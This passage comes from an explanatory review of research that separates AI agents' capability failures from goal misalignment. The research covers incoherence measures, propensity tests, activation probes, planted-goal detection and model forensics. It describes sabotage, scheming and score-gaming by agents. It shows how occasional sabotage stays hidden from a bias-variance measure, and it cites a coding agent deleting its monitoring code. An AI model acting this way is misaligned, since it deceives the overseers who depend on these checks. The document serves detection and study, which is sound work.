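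A flag also can't show how much of the shift would remain if ability had stayed the same. The ability tests record only answers, so a model that has learned from bad examples to give wrong answers to mathematics questions will do worse on a mathematics test even if it could still solve every problem. The flag would then suggest lost ability where the model's aims had changed. The tests can also miss real damage. Qwen3-8B gained one point on them, but its share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points. The benchmark leaves out incoherent answers, so its figures for that model describe a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative set of answers.

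### Abilities and tendencies in one model

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, represent an agent's abilities and its *propensities*, or systematic tendencies, with related equations. For ability they use a standard curve from psychological testing. An agent with ability $\theta$ succeeds at a task of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$P=\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

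where $a$ controls how steep the curve is. More ability always raises the chance of success. A propensity helps only within a band, because both too little and too much of it can cause failure:

$$P=A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the ends of the band. One of the paper's examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless agent takes the 1% chance and a slightly overcautious one takes the $10, so the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1 on the paper's scale.

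Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the curve steeper for narrow bands by replacing $a$ with $a'=a+e^{1/r}-1$, where $r$ is half the width of the band. They then set $A=\sigma(a'r)^{-2}$, so that an agent in the middle of the band always succeeds. With $a=1$ and a band from −2 to 2, an agent at 2 succeeds 54% of the time and an agent at 3 succeeds 17%.

The tests covered four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, which is the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about. Each had about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that ability shouldn't matter much. Twelve language models answered them under instructions to show the tendency at levels from −3 to +3. For most combinations of model and tendency, the estimated levels correlated with the instructed levels at 0.9 or more, though some models' introversion estimates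 barely changed. Without any instructions, Llama 3.2 was strongly risk-seeking, scoring −2.79 on risk aversion.

The researchers then trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. One version used only the question's demands on 18 abilities, and others added its demands on propensities. They measured accuracy by the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. On 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, propensities usually added 0.02 or 0.03 to scores that averaged just under 0.7. On six existing tests not designed around propensities, they added 0.019 when the classifier faced a test it hadn't trained on ($p=0.0068$), but brought no significant improvement on familiar tests. The gains are real but small, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect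 propensities to matter more when agents work for a long time or deal with others, though they have not yet tested this.

A propensity is not the same as a goal. An agent that takes a red pot with $100 over a blue pot with $200 may well value redness, but an agent that answers questions beyond its knowledge may want to impress people, or it may believe it knows the answer.

The shape of the curve isn't enough to tell an ability from a propensity either. As the upper end of the band moves towards infinity, the propensity equation becomes the ability equation, so a tendency that helped on every question in a test would look exactly like an ability. The rule that more ability always helps applies only to success at the task being scored. For example, the purchasing agent that wanted high survey scores left its principal 40 dollars worse off when it learned the truth about the gift cards.

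Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since released questions for 28 propensities, including need for power, conformity and Machiavellianism, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. A language model wrote 8,376 questions, each with an intended band, and a second model judged each question's band without seeing the intended one. The judged and intended bands matched exactly in 30.5% of cases and to within one level at both ends in 83.2%. Since both models worked from the same written definitions, this checks only whether the questions are consistent with those definitions. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the questions to measure any AI system.

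### From many tasks to one failure

A principal usually wants to know why her agent failed on a particular occasion, which a separation that holds across many tasks or models doesn't explain. The 43% that Dai and colleagues report is a share of the differences between models, so if the café's agent wastes $60 of milk, the principal can't conclude that about $26 of the loss came from weak ability. If all 14 models were equally able, ability would explain none of the differences between them, even if weak ability caused every one of their failures.

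An agent's own record is more relevant, but it still leaves a wide range for the share of failures that came from unused ability. Suppose an agent fails at 20 tasks out of 100, and tests of its separate skills predict that it would fail at 12 if it used its full ability. If those 12 are all among the 20 it failed, then the other 8 failures, or 40%, came from unused ability. But the agent might have succeeded at some of the 12 by luck. If it succeeded at all 12, full use of its ability would have prevented all 20 failures. The true share is somewhere between 40% and 100%, and the two totals aren't enough to narrow it further.

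Such rates do help investigators decide where to look first. In Mavali and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 followed 73% of the distractors it saw. If an agent built on that model creates a file nobody asked for, a good first guess is that it followed a stray instruction. To confirm this, someone has to find the instruction in that run's record and check that the agent read it before creating the file.

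The principal can also rerun the agent from the start of the task it failed. If it fails nine times out of ten on the whole task, but only once in ten when she leads it through the steps, its separate skills were probably good enough. She would still need to learn whether it couldn't combine them or was trying to do something else.

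## Whether consistent errors reveal a wrong goal

Rerunning a failed task also shows whether the agent makes the same error each time. If the café's agent orders 160 litres of milk on every rerun, it seems to be aiming for that amount. If it orders 40 on half the reruns and 160 on the others, it seems unable to control the number. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) turns this contrast into a measure, to study whether advanced AI will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

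The measure divides the error, averaged over many runs of the same task, into two parts:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance},\qquad \text{Incoherence}=\frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

*Bias* is how far the average result lies from the correct one, and *variance* is how widely the results scatter around their average. The café needs 100 litres, so both agents have an average squared error of 3,600. The error of the agent that always orders 160 is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The other agent's orders average exactly 100, so its error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. Hägele and colleagues liken an incoherence of 0 to the classic misalignment risk and 1 to the hot mess.

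### Longer reasoning and larger models

The main tests, run in summer 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (many school and university subjects), filled in safety questionnaires, and tried to complete 500 software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified. Each model attempted every item about 30 times.

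In every task, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors were. This might only reflect difficulty, since models reason longer about harder questions, and *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that such comparisons are not enough to establish the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues partly answer this by splitting the runs on each question at the median reasoning length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. Long reasoning may still be a symptom rather than a cause, because a model that has lost track of the problem tends to keep reasoning. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so length alone doesn't seem to cause incoherence.

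The effect of model size on incoherence varied with question difficulty and model family. The researchers sorted questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On the easier MMLU questions, larger models' errors were less incoherent. On the hardest group, incoherence tended to rise with size for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that larger models are less consistent on even the hardest questions. Each sample in the scaling tests was a single letter, and for such answers incoherence is roughly the number of samples that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 of 100 questions and gets each of the other 60 wrong one time in ten. In each round, it averages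 6 departures from its usual answers and 46 wrong answers, so its incoherence is 0.13. A large model that always gives the same wrong answer to 2 questions and gets each of the other 98 wrong one time in twenty averages 4.9 departures and 6.9 wrong answers, so its incoherence is 0.71. The large model departs from its usual answers less often, but its incoherence is higher because it has far fewer consistent errors.

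Graham and colleagues checked the real data with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three model families.

### Models that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function was a four-dimensional bowl, 50 times as sharply curved in one direction as in another. The training data were 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. At test time, each model took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points, and the researchers compared the end points with the bottom of the bowl.

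Larger models did better, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. The researchers conclude that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it over a long sequence of actions.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that bias from a lack of ability is not bias from a lack of propensity. All the models learned from paths to the same point. The small ones lost the path and stalled, and nothing suggests that they preferred where they stopped. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the “Hot Mess” paper's five authors, replied that a lack of ability could itself cause a propensity. That is a fair use of the word, but then a principal can no longer tell from her agent's propensity whether to improve its skills or its objective.

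The variance in this experiment also has a different source from the variance in the other tests. The small models always chose the most likely next token, so the same starting point always led to the same path, and the variance came from differences between starting points.

### The survey behind the theory

The phrase "hot mess" comes from a survey of fourteen researchers by Sohl-Dickstein (2023). Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, which included how well "a single fixed utility function" could explain each one's behaviour. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, entities ranked as smarter tended to rank as less coherent.

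Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and noted that the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Raters may also find it harder to see what a smarter animal is trying to do. Readers who replied to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suspected that the raters had mistaken simplicity for coherence. An oak tree won't pull a lever to get water when it is dry, yet its behaviour is easier to summarise than a rat's.

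In the later dispute about scale, RobertM wrote that incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answered that incoherence rose robustly with intelligence in two of three settings. Those two are the survey and the imitation optimiser, neither of which measures a working language model. In their revised summary, the authors call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent, which fits the evidence better.

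### Industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues take their results as some evidence that advanced AI will tend to fail through something like industrial accidents, and less often by coherently pursuing a goal nobody trained it for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about AI that coherently pursues a badly chosen goal its developers trained it for, and they think research on that problem is now relatively more important.

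They note that the measure needs a well-defined target, such as a correct answer or a unit test, so it reveals little about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. They also didn't study what causes the scatter. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they expect it to dominate where developers specify the objective badly and models become very capable.

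After the criticism, one of the authors agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they studied. The narrower name helps because it doesn't imply that a high score means muddled thinking, and it leaves open whether consistent errors come from a wrong goal.

### The right goal and a bad thermometer

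Suppose the café's agent also controls the fridge. It has the same goal as the owner, to keep the fridge at 4°C, but its thermometer reads five degrees low. When the fridge is at 9°C, the agent reads 4°C and leaves the controls alone. It does this on every run, and the milk spoils. The squared error is 25, all of it bias, and the incoherence is 0. By the analogy, this is a clear case of misalignment, even though the whole loss comes from a false belief and would disappear if someone replaced the thermometer.

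Now suppose the thermometer reads five degrees too low on half the runs and five degrees too high on the other half. The fridge ends up at 9°C or −1°C, which averages 4°C. The squared error is still 25, but it is now all variance, so the incoherence has risen from 0 to 1 even though the agent has the same goal and equally large errors in its beliefs.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, describes a related failure she calls epistemic drift, in which a model stays consistent while its outputs gradually diverge from the facts. She argues that the measure can't detect it. Drift would in fact show up as bias if there were a correct target to compare against, but it would look the same as the pursuit of a wrong goal. Without such a target, it wouldn't show up at all.

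The paper's own data also support this. On GPQA, both bias and variance rose on the questions that took models longest, though variance rose faster. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a hard chemistry question thirty times, the answer probably reflects a mistaken belief. Treating that bias as evidence of a wrong goal would imply that models aim for wrong answers most when the chemistry is hardest, which seems implausible.

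### A wrong goal in one run out of ten

Inconsistent errors can also come from a wrong goal. Suppose a purchasing agent deliberately sabotages its principal's order in 10% of runs and does the job perfectly in the rest. If a good order scores 1 and a sabotaged one scores 0, the average score is 0.9 and the squared bias is $(1-0.9)^2=0.01$. The variance is $0.9\times0.1^2+0.1\times0.9^2=0.09$. The total error is therefore 0.1, and 90% of it counts as incoherent, although a wrong goal caused every failure.

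The calculation that Hägele and colleagues use for SWE-Bench, where each unit test passes or fails, can be applied to a single test. If the agent fails a share $q$ of its runs, the error is $q$, the squared bias is $q^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$. The incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is therefore $1-q$, the success rate. For a single pass-or-fail test, then, incoherence gives no information about the cause of failure beyond what the failure rate gives.

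The main multiple-choice measure uses the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer instead of squared error. The last column of the table applies the approximation from Graham and colleagues to an agent that deliberately gives the same wrong answer in some runs and the right answer in the others.

| Share of runs with the wrong goal | Incoherence, squared error | Incoherence, main multiple-choice measure |
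|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

With the logarithmic measure, the bias is almost zero whenever the most common answer is correct, so occasional sabotage counts as pure incoherence until it happens in half the runs. The paper also reports results with the Brier score, a squared-error measure for probabilities, which gives the same figures as the middle column.

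RobertM complained that the paper basically assumes away deceptive schemers, AI systems that hide a wrong goal until they can act on it. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", because it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. That is right if the system does so every time it faces the same situation, but not if it acts only occasionally, as a system trying to avoid detection has reason to do. The chance that 30 test runs include no sabotage is about 4% if the agent sabotages one run in ten, and 74% if it sabotages one in a hundred.

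David Johnston gave the best defence of the inference in the discussion under RobertM's post. He argued that an agent with great general skill and a fixed wrong objective should know which action best serves that objective and take it every time. Scattered failures in a very capable system therefore count against its having such an objective, though Johnston didn't claim to know how strongly. The argument seems sound where one action is clearly best, as in CoinRun, where the agent ran past the coin in level after level. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, as a poker player does when bluffing, so even perfect play would count as incoherent.

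Models trained into bad behaviour can be very inconsistent. Graham and colleagues asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each. The questions had a clear meaning and either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. A second model sorted the answers to each question into incompatible positions. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave about 1.06 positions per question on average, while a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave about 2.4. When asked whether it had goals its developers hadn't intended, the GPT-4.1 version said in one run that it strove for "maximum power and influence", and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place.

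It is hard to say what goal that model has, if any. Its score on school mathematics also fell from 94% to 78%, so lost ability may explain some of the contradictions. But other narrowly trained versions contradicted themselves more than ordinary models without doing worse at mathematics.

### What repetition tells a principal

Each kind of cause can produce either kind of error:

| Cause | Same error every run | Error varies between runs |
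|---|---|---|
| False belief | The thermometer always reads five degrees low | The thermometer is five degrees off in a random direction |
| Weak planning | The agent always adds its safety margin twice | The agent sometimes loses track of a long calculation |
| Wrong goal | The agent always buys for high survey scores | The agent sabotages one order in ten |

The measure does not separate ability from goals because it compares results with one another and with a target, and an agent's beliefs, planning and objective can each be stable or unstable. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes a similar criticism of the right-hand column alone, where failures with different causes need different fixes.

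Across many tasks, incoherence shows whether an agent's failures recur on the same tasks. Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks repeatedly, and each fails 10% of its attempts. If one fails the same ten tasks every time, its incoherence is 0. If the other fails each task one time in ten, its incoherence is 0.9. A principal can keep the first agent away from the ten tasks it fails, but she can't avoid the second agent's failures this way because they can occur on any task.

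She can also learn whether repetition would help. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several o4-mini answers to each GPQA question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. If the purchasing agent sabotages each run independently, taking the majority choice of three runs cuts the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%, though its goal is just as bad. Repeated runs won't cool the fridge. Hägele and colleagues point out that repetition also doesn't help when the agent has to take actions in the world that it can't undo.

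A consistent failure is easier to investigate than an occasional one, whatever its cause. The owner can replace the thermometer, run the fridge agent once more and see whether the temperature changes. But if she changes the saboteur's instructions and the next order is fine, she has learned almost nothing, because nine orders in ten were already fine. She needs about 30 good orders in a row before luck is unlikely to explain them.

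## Looking for beliefs and values inside the model

Anyone who could read the fridge agent's thermometer would know why the milk spoils. A trained network has no such display, but researchers can record its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, and try to read its beliefs from those. Their usual tool is a *probe*, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) defines as a small classifier trained on the frozen activations of a larger model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, probes began with language researchers who wanted to know whether a network represents grammar.

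The café agent's behaviour leaves open whether it rented the festival stall because it put the chance of a festival at 50%, or because it knew the chance was 20% and cared too much about busy days. A probe might show which explanation is right. The owner could run the agent on several hundred past weeks, record its activations, and train a probe to tell weeks with a festival from weeks without one. She could then apply the probe to the week of the rental. A reading near 50% would suggest the false belief, and a reading near 20% would suggest the wrong goal.

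But the owner has no record of what the agent believed, so she has to train the probe on what happened. If the probe's output is wrong, the agent may be mistaken or the probe may have misread it. Even a correct output shows only that the information is present in the agent's activations. If the fridge agent receives a weather forecast with its other inputs, a probe can probably find the weather there, whether or not the agent uses it to set the temperature. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) gives the same warning about any concept that researchers read from a model's intermediate states.

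### Reading a maze from activations

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues probed gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI language model. Each time, they showed it a whole maze drawn in text characters and asked for one move towards a marked goal. They could calculate the shortest route, so they knew which moves were best. The model chose a best move 97.3% of the time in 7-by-7 mazes and 78.7% in 15-by-15 mazes.

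To check that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout, the researchers mirrored, rotated and transposed the mazes, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes makes a maze harder, and none made a statistically significant difference to the results. But the test could miss some quirks. For example, a model that tends to move right does better in some mazes and worse in their mirror images, and these differences can cancel out over many random mazes.

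A useless key affected the model's behaviour. The model handled mazes with a locked door and a key almost perfectly, but when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key, although these were only about 3% of all its moves. In mazes with two equally short routes, one past a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% in the same mazes without the key.

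Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It may therefore value keys, or it may believe that it could need one. The prompt did explain that keys open doors. Langosco and colleagues' results with a key-collecting agent left the same question open.

The researchers then trained probes to predict what was in each square of the maze, using activations from just before the model began to reason. One probe, a small neural network, was correct about 70% of the time. Its maps were blurred, but on average they placed the model and the goal less than two steps from their true positions. After the model had reasoned, the maps were less accurate, but a decoder identified the model's next move 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5% before reasoning.

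Arghal and colleagues used these maps to estimate how many of the model's mistakes came from false beliefs. They worked out which moves would have been best if the decoded map were the real maze. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes were among those moves, so the researchers attribute a substantial share of its failures to a faulty picture of the maze.

It is hard to know how much of the 57.9% is luck, because there are only four moves and a map with random errors would also turn some mistakes into best moves. Averaged over the five maze sizes, the model's moves fitted the real maze (86.9%) better than the decoded maps (82.5%). Moves that were wrong on the map were usually right in the real maze, which suggests that the model had information the probe missed. Repeating the calculation with errors of the same size placed at random would show how much of the 57.9% to discount.

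### The belief-action gap

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues estimated the model's values as well as its beliefs. They used gpt-oss-20b again, in a single 9-by-9 maze with a key and a locked door. Probes for the model's position, the key and the door together gave a probability $\hat q(s)$ for each possible state $s$ of the maze. The researchers inferred the values from the model's moves, assuming noisy rationality.

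Let $g(s,a)$ be the inferred value of the state that move $a$ leads to from $s$, let $a_t$ be the move the model made, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over states weighted by $\hat q$. Then

$$\begin{aligned} \Delta &= \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a g(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[g(s,a_t)\big] && \text{(expected local regret)}\\ R &= \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[g(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[g(s,a_t)\big] && \text{(belief-action gap)}\\ I &= \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a g(s,a)\big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[g(s,a)\big] && \text{(value of perfect state information)} \end{aligned}$$

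and $\Delta=R+I$. The regret compares the model's move with the best move in each state it might be in. The belief-action gap is how much worse the move is than the best single move the model could have chosen given its uncertainty. The value of perfect state information is how much more it could expect to gain if it learned the true state before choosing.

The festival stall example shows how this works when the beliefs and values are known. Renting gains $200 if there is a festival and loses $100 if there isn't. In each row of the table, the agent rents, and the owner loses $40 on average.

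| The agent's belief and values | Gap $R$ | Information value $I$ | Regret $\Delta$ | Cause of the owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the chance is 50%, values money as she does | 0 | 50 | 50 | False belief |
| Knows the chance is 20%, values money 2.5 times as much as she does on festival days and 0.625 times as much on other days | 0 | 50 | 50 | Wrong goal |
| Knows the chance is 20%, values money as she does, rents anyway | 40 | 40 | 80 | Weak planning |

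Only the bad planner has a nonzero gap, because the other two agents each do what is best given their own beliefs and values. An agent that sabotaged its principal with perfect efficiency would also have a gap of zero, since the formulas use the agent's values and not the principal's. To tell the false belief from the wrong goal, the owner would have to examine the formulas' inputs by checking the probe's reading of the chance and comparing the agent's values with her own.

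Okcu and colleagues applied the formulas to 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions. For each decision, they compared the model's move after reasoning with its move when forced to answer immediately.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected local regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

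They conclude that reasoning brought the model's moves closer to what its beliefs and values recommended, even though the probes gave a less certain picture of the maze. On the 762 decisions in states the probes had not trained on, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199, while regret hardly changed.

### How good the inferred values are

The inferred values predict 45.2% of the model's moves in states not used for fitting, where random guessing would get 25%. For the moves made without reasoning, they predict only 29.2%. The activations contain enough information to do better. In a separate experiment in a four-room maze, the same method predicted 45.4% of the model's own moves, but when the researchers trained it on shortest-route moves instead, it predicted 96.0% of those.

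The goal stated in the prompt may describe the model better than the inferred values do. When Okcu and colleagues asked for the model's preferred move at many points in its reasoning, 76.7% of its answers were on a shortest route. The comparison is rough, because a state can have several shortest routes and the method outputs only one move.

When the inferred values predict the model's moves poorly, the gap is hard to interpret, because a move they rank low adds to the gap whether the model failed to act on its values or the researchers got its values wrong. The method can also mistake a failure for a value. If bad planning led the agent in the last row of the stall table to rent every time, the method would infer that it values renting, and its gap of 40 would disappear. Under the assumption of noisy rationality, consistent mistakes tend to count as values and erratic ones as part of the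 gap.

The values before and after reasoning are hard to compare because the researchers fitted the two sets separately, so the units may differ. The gap's share of the regret doesn't depend on the units, and it fell from 69% to 46%, but less precise probes could also produce this fall. In states outside their training data, the probes identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, although the maze was in the prompt throughout. Averaging over more possible positions tends to make the moves look more alike, which shrinks the gap.

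Okcu and colleagues also looked at the 2,465 decisions for which every probe's best guess was right both times. The gap fell there too, from 0.514 to 0.288. This helps, but the probes' uncertainty also rose in those decisions, and nearly all of the decisions came from states used to train the probes.

### Knowing about a wall and walking into it

Some of the study's evidence doesn't depend on inferred values. The researchers asked the model directly about its surroundings, and in three decisions where it walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. These cases are illustrative, and the model answered the questions in a separate run, so it may have worked out that the way was blocked only when asked.

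Asking the model directly also revealed information that the probes missed. In 15 states, the model correctly reported whether each neighbouring square was a wall, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73.3% to 100% depending on the direction and on whether the model had reasoned. A probe's failure to find a belief is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

A larger set of decisions shows the same gap between the model's beliefs and its choices. While the model reasoned, its preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of those cases, all six of its reports about the walls, the key and the door were correct, so false beliefs about those facts can't explain these 66 changes. Weak planning seems the most likely cause, because nothing suggests that the model had a goal of taking a longer route.

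Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing that information and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Okcu and colleagues edited a model's written reasoning, adding a sentence saying that its second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice if it had given the move it made without the edit a probability below 0.7. It still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more.

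Edits to activations did much less. Pushing the activations towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal size. Replacing the activations for the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Arghal and colleagues similarly never changed the model's move in 456 trials of editing activations one layer at a time, but editing all the layers together always changed it.

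These weak effects don't prove that the model ignores the information. Okcu and colleagues edited that stretch of reasoning because a probe could read from it how settled the model's choice was, but the activations the probe reads may not be the ones that determine the move. The model can also go back to earlier parts of its reasoning, which the edits didn't change.

### Reading values that the model uses

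A stronger test for a wrong goal would need a measure of the agent's values that doesn't rely on the choices in dispute. The measure should predict choices in new situations and change when the agent's values change. Editing the internal representation being measured should change what the agent chooses without changing what it knows. Researchers would also have to compare the measured values with the principal's.

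Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, come closest to this. They had Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, choose between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to fit a score for each task. They then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. Its predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual scores. The probe normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but the order reversed when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. The order did not reverse for a probe given only another model's encoding of the same text.

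Editing the activations also changed how often the model chose a given task, from about 1% to 99% of the time depending on the edit's direction and strength. Random edits of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses what the probe measures. But the probe learned from the model's choices, so it still relies on an assumption about how choices reveal preferences. A high score also doesn't explain why the model favours a task. A buyer might rate supplier C highly because it wants high survey scores, or because it wrongly believes its principal wants them.

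*The Value Axis* (2026) reports a related signal in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It is a direction in the model's activations that indicates whether the model is on the right track, and changing it changes the model's confidence. A principal might check whether such a signal rises with her profit or with the survey score. But the signal may not match what the agent does. The CoinRun agent's internal estimates of reward peaked at the wall, yet the agent kept running.

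In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals in a 32-billion-parameter programming model that had to carry out a list of tasks in order. They found 122 attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information forward from earlier text, whose output identified the next task. Three tokens before the code for that task began, the researchers could describe the task in words more than 90% of the time. When they copied the heads' output into a program in a different language, the model carried out the same task there in about 87% of cases.

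The model appears to look up its task in the prompt repeatedly instead of carrying a fixed goal forward. When the researchers changed what a wider set of 250 heads read from the task list, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. If gpt-oss-20b works similarly, that would help explain why narrow edits to its activations had so little effect. But the prompt stated every task in these experiments, while a principal who suspects a wrong goal is looking for one that nobody wrote down. Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried their method on a model whose training on risky financial advice had made it misbehave more widely. The readings from this model suggested more drastic advice than those from the original model, but the readings didn't always match the answers the models gave.

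In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained an interpreter that turns a model's activations into a list of instructions, including hidden ones that steer users towards certain products. They describe it as a first step towards finding which instructions guide the model's behaviour. An instruction may be on the list only because the model has read it.

### Testing the methods on planted goals

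Researchers can check what a tool reads from a model's internals by training the model to follow a rule they already know. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request only when logging is off. A second AI system saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict others, with or without help from a tool that reads the model's internals. When the models explained their rules honestly, the tools added nothing beyond those explanations. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, methods that measure how strongly the output depends on each part of the input raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points.

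The other tools gave no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues found that the tools' readings mostly reflected what was in the input, whether or not it affected the decision. For example, a tool might show that a model had registered the user's trust score when the model's rule didn't use it.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more successful search. The researchers planted aims such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, found internal features that matched each aim, and suppressed them. The planted behaviour fell from 100% of test responses to zero. However, they had found the features in transcripts where the model was already promoting the dessert, so the features may represent talk about mousse rather than an aim to promote it. Suppressing them only while the model processed the prompt had no effect, which fits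 that interpretation.

Methods that detect planted goals may not work as well on goals that a model picks up in ordinary training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models that show the same planted behaviour equally strongly but acquired it through different kinds of training. Activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words, detected the behaviour much better in some models than in others. If an oracle finds no score-seeking goal in the purchasing agent, the agent may therefore still have one, even if the oracle might have detected an equally strong goal in a model trained another way.

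Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that there is always a goal inside the model to find. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that different networks, or even different parts of one network, can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given a network's weights did no better than chance at identifying its task. This is a reason not to expect a probe trained on one model to work on another, but it has little bearing on probing activations within a single model, as the maze studies did.

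Their other argument is harder to answer. A mouse may be searching for cheese but register only that it wants something yellow, so its goal depends partly on what is yellow in its surroundings. A perfect reading of the mouse's internal state would show only "yellow". Whether that counts as the right goal depends on whether the mouse will ever encounter yellow things that aren't cheese, such as lemons.

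## Investigating why a model misbehaved

Suppose a company finds that its coding agent has deleted the code that monitors it. The agent may have been trying to make the system faster, in which case a filter that holds every deletion until a person approves it should prevent a repeat. But if the agent meant to escape oversight, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) uses an example like this to introduce *model forensics*, which means trying to establish why a model did something harmful once it has been caught. Earlier versions of the work call this "model incrimination".

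The investigators use Shah and colleagues' distinction between mistakes, where a system doesn't realise that it is causing harm, and misalignment, where it knows that it is acting against people's intentions. This only partly matches the distinction between capability shortfall and goal divergence. If the purchasing agent values survey scores for their own sake and assumes that its principal does too, any loss from pursuing them is goal divergence, but the action is a mistake because the agent doesn't know the principal would object.

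Many motives fit any one action, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete record of behaviour would not leave only one. Forensic investigators compare a few explanations they find plausible, rather than trying to rule out every motive that fits. They call a simple factor a motive if it helps explain what the model does in a variety of situations. They hope this definition lets them avoid deciding whether the model has coherent, human-like motives. The model may not have them, since one part of a network could drive an action while another part represents it as wrong.

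### Reading the reasoning, then changing the task

*Model Incrimination* (2026) sets out a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to form hypotheses about why it acted. Because the chain of thought may misrepresent what drove the action, they then test the hypotheses by changing the model's instructions or surroundings and running it again. Since nobody knows the true motive, investigators judge a hypothesis by whether independent experiments agree.

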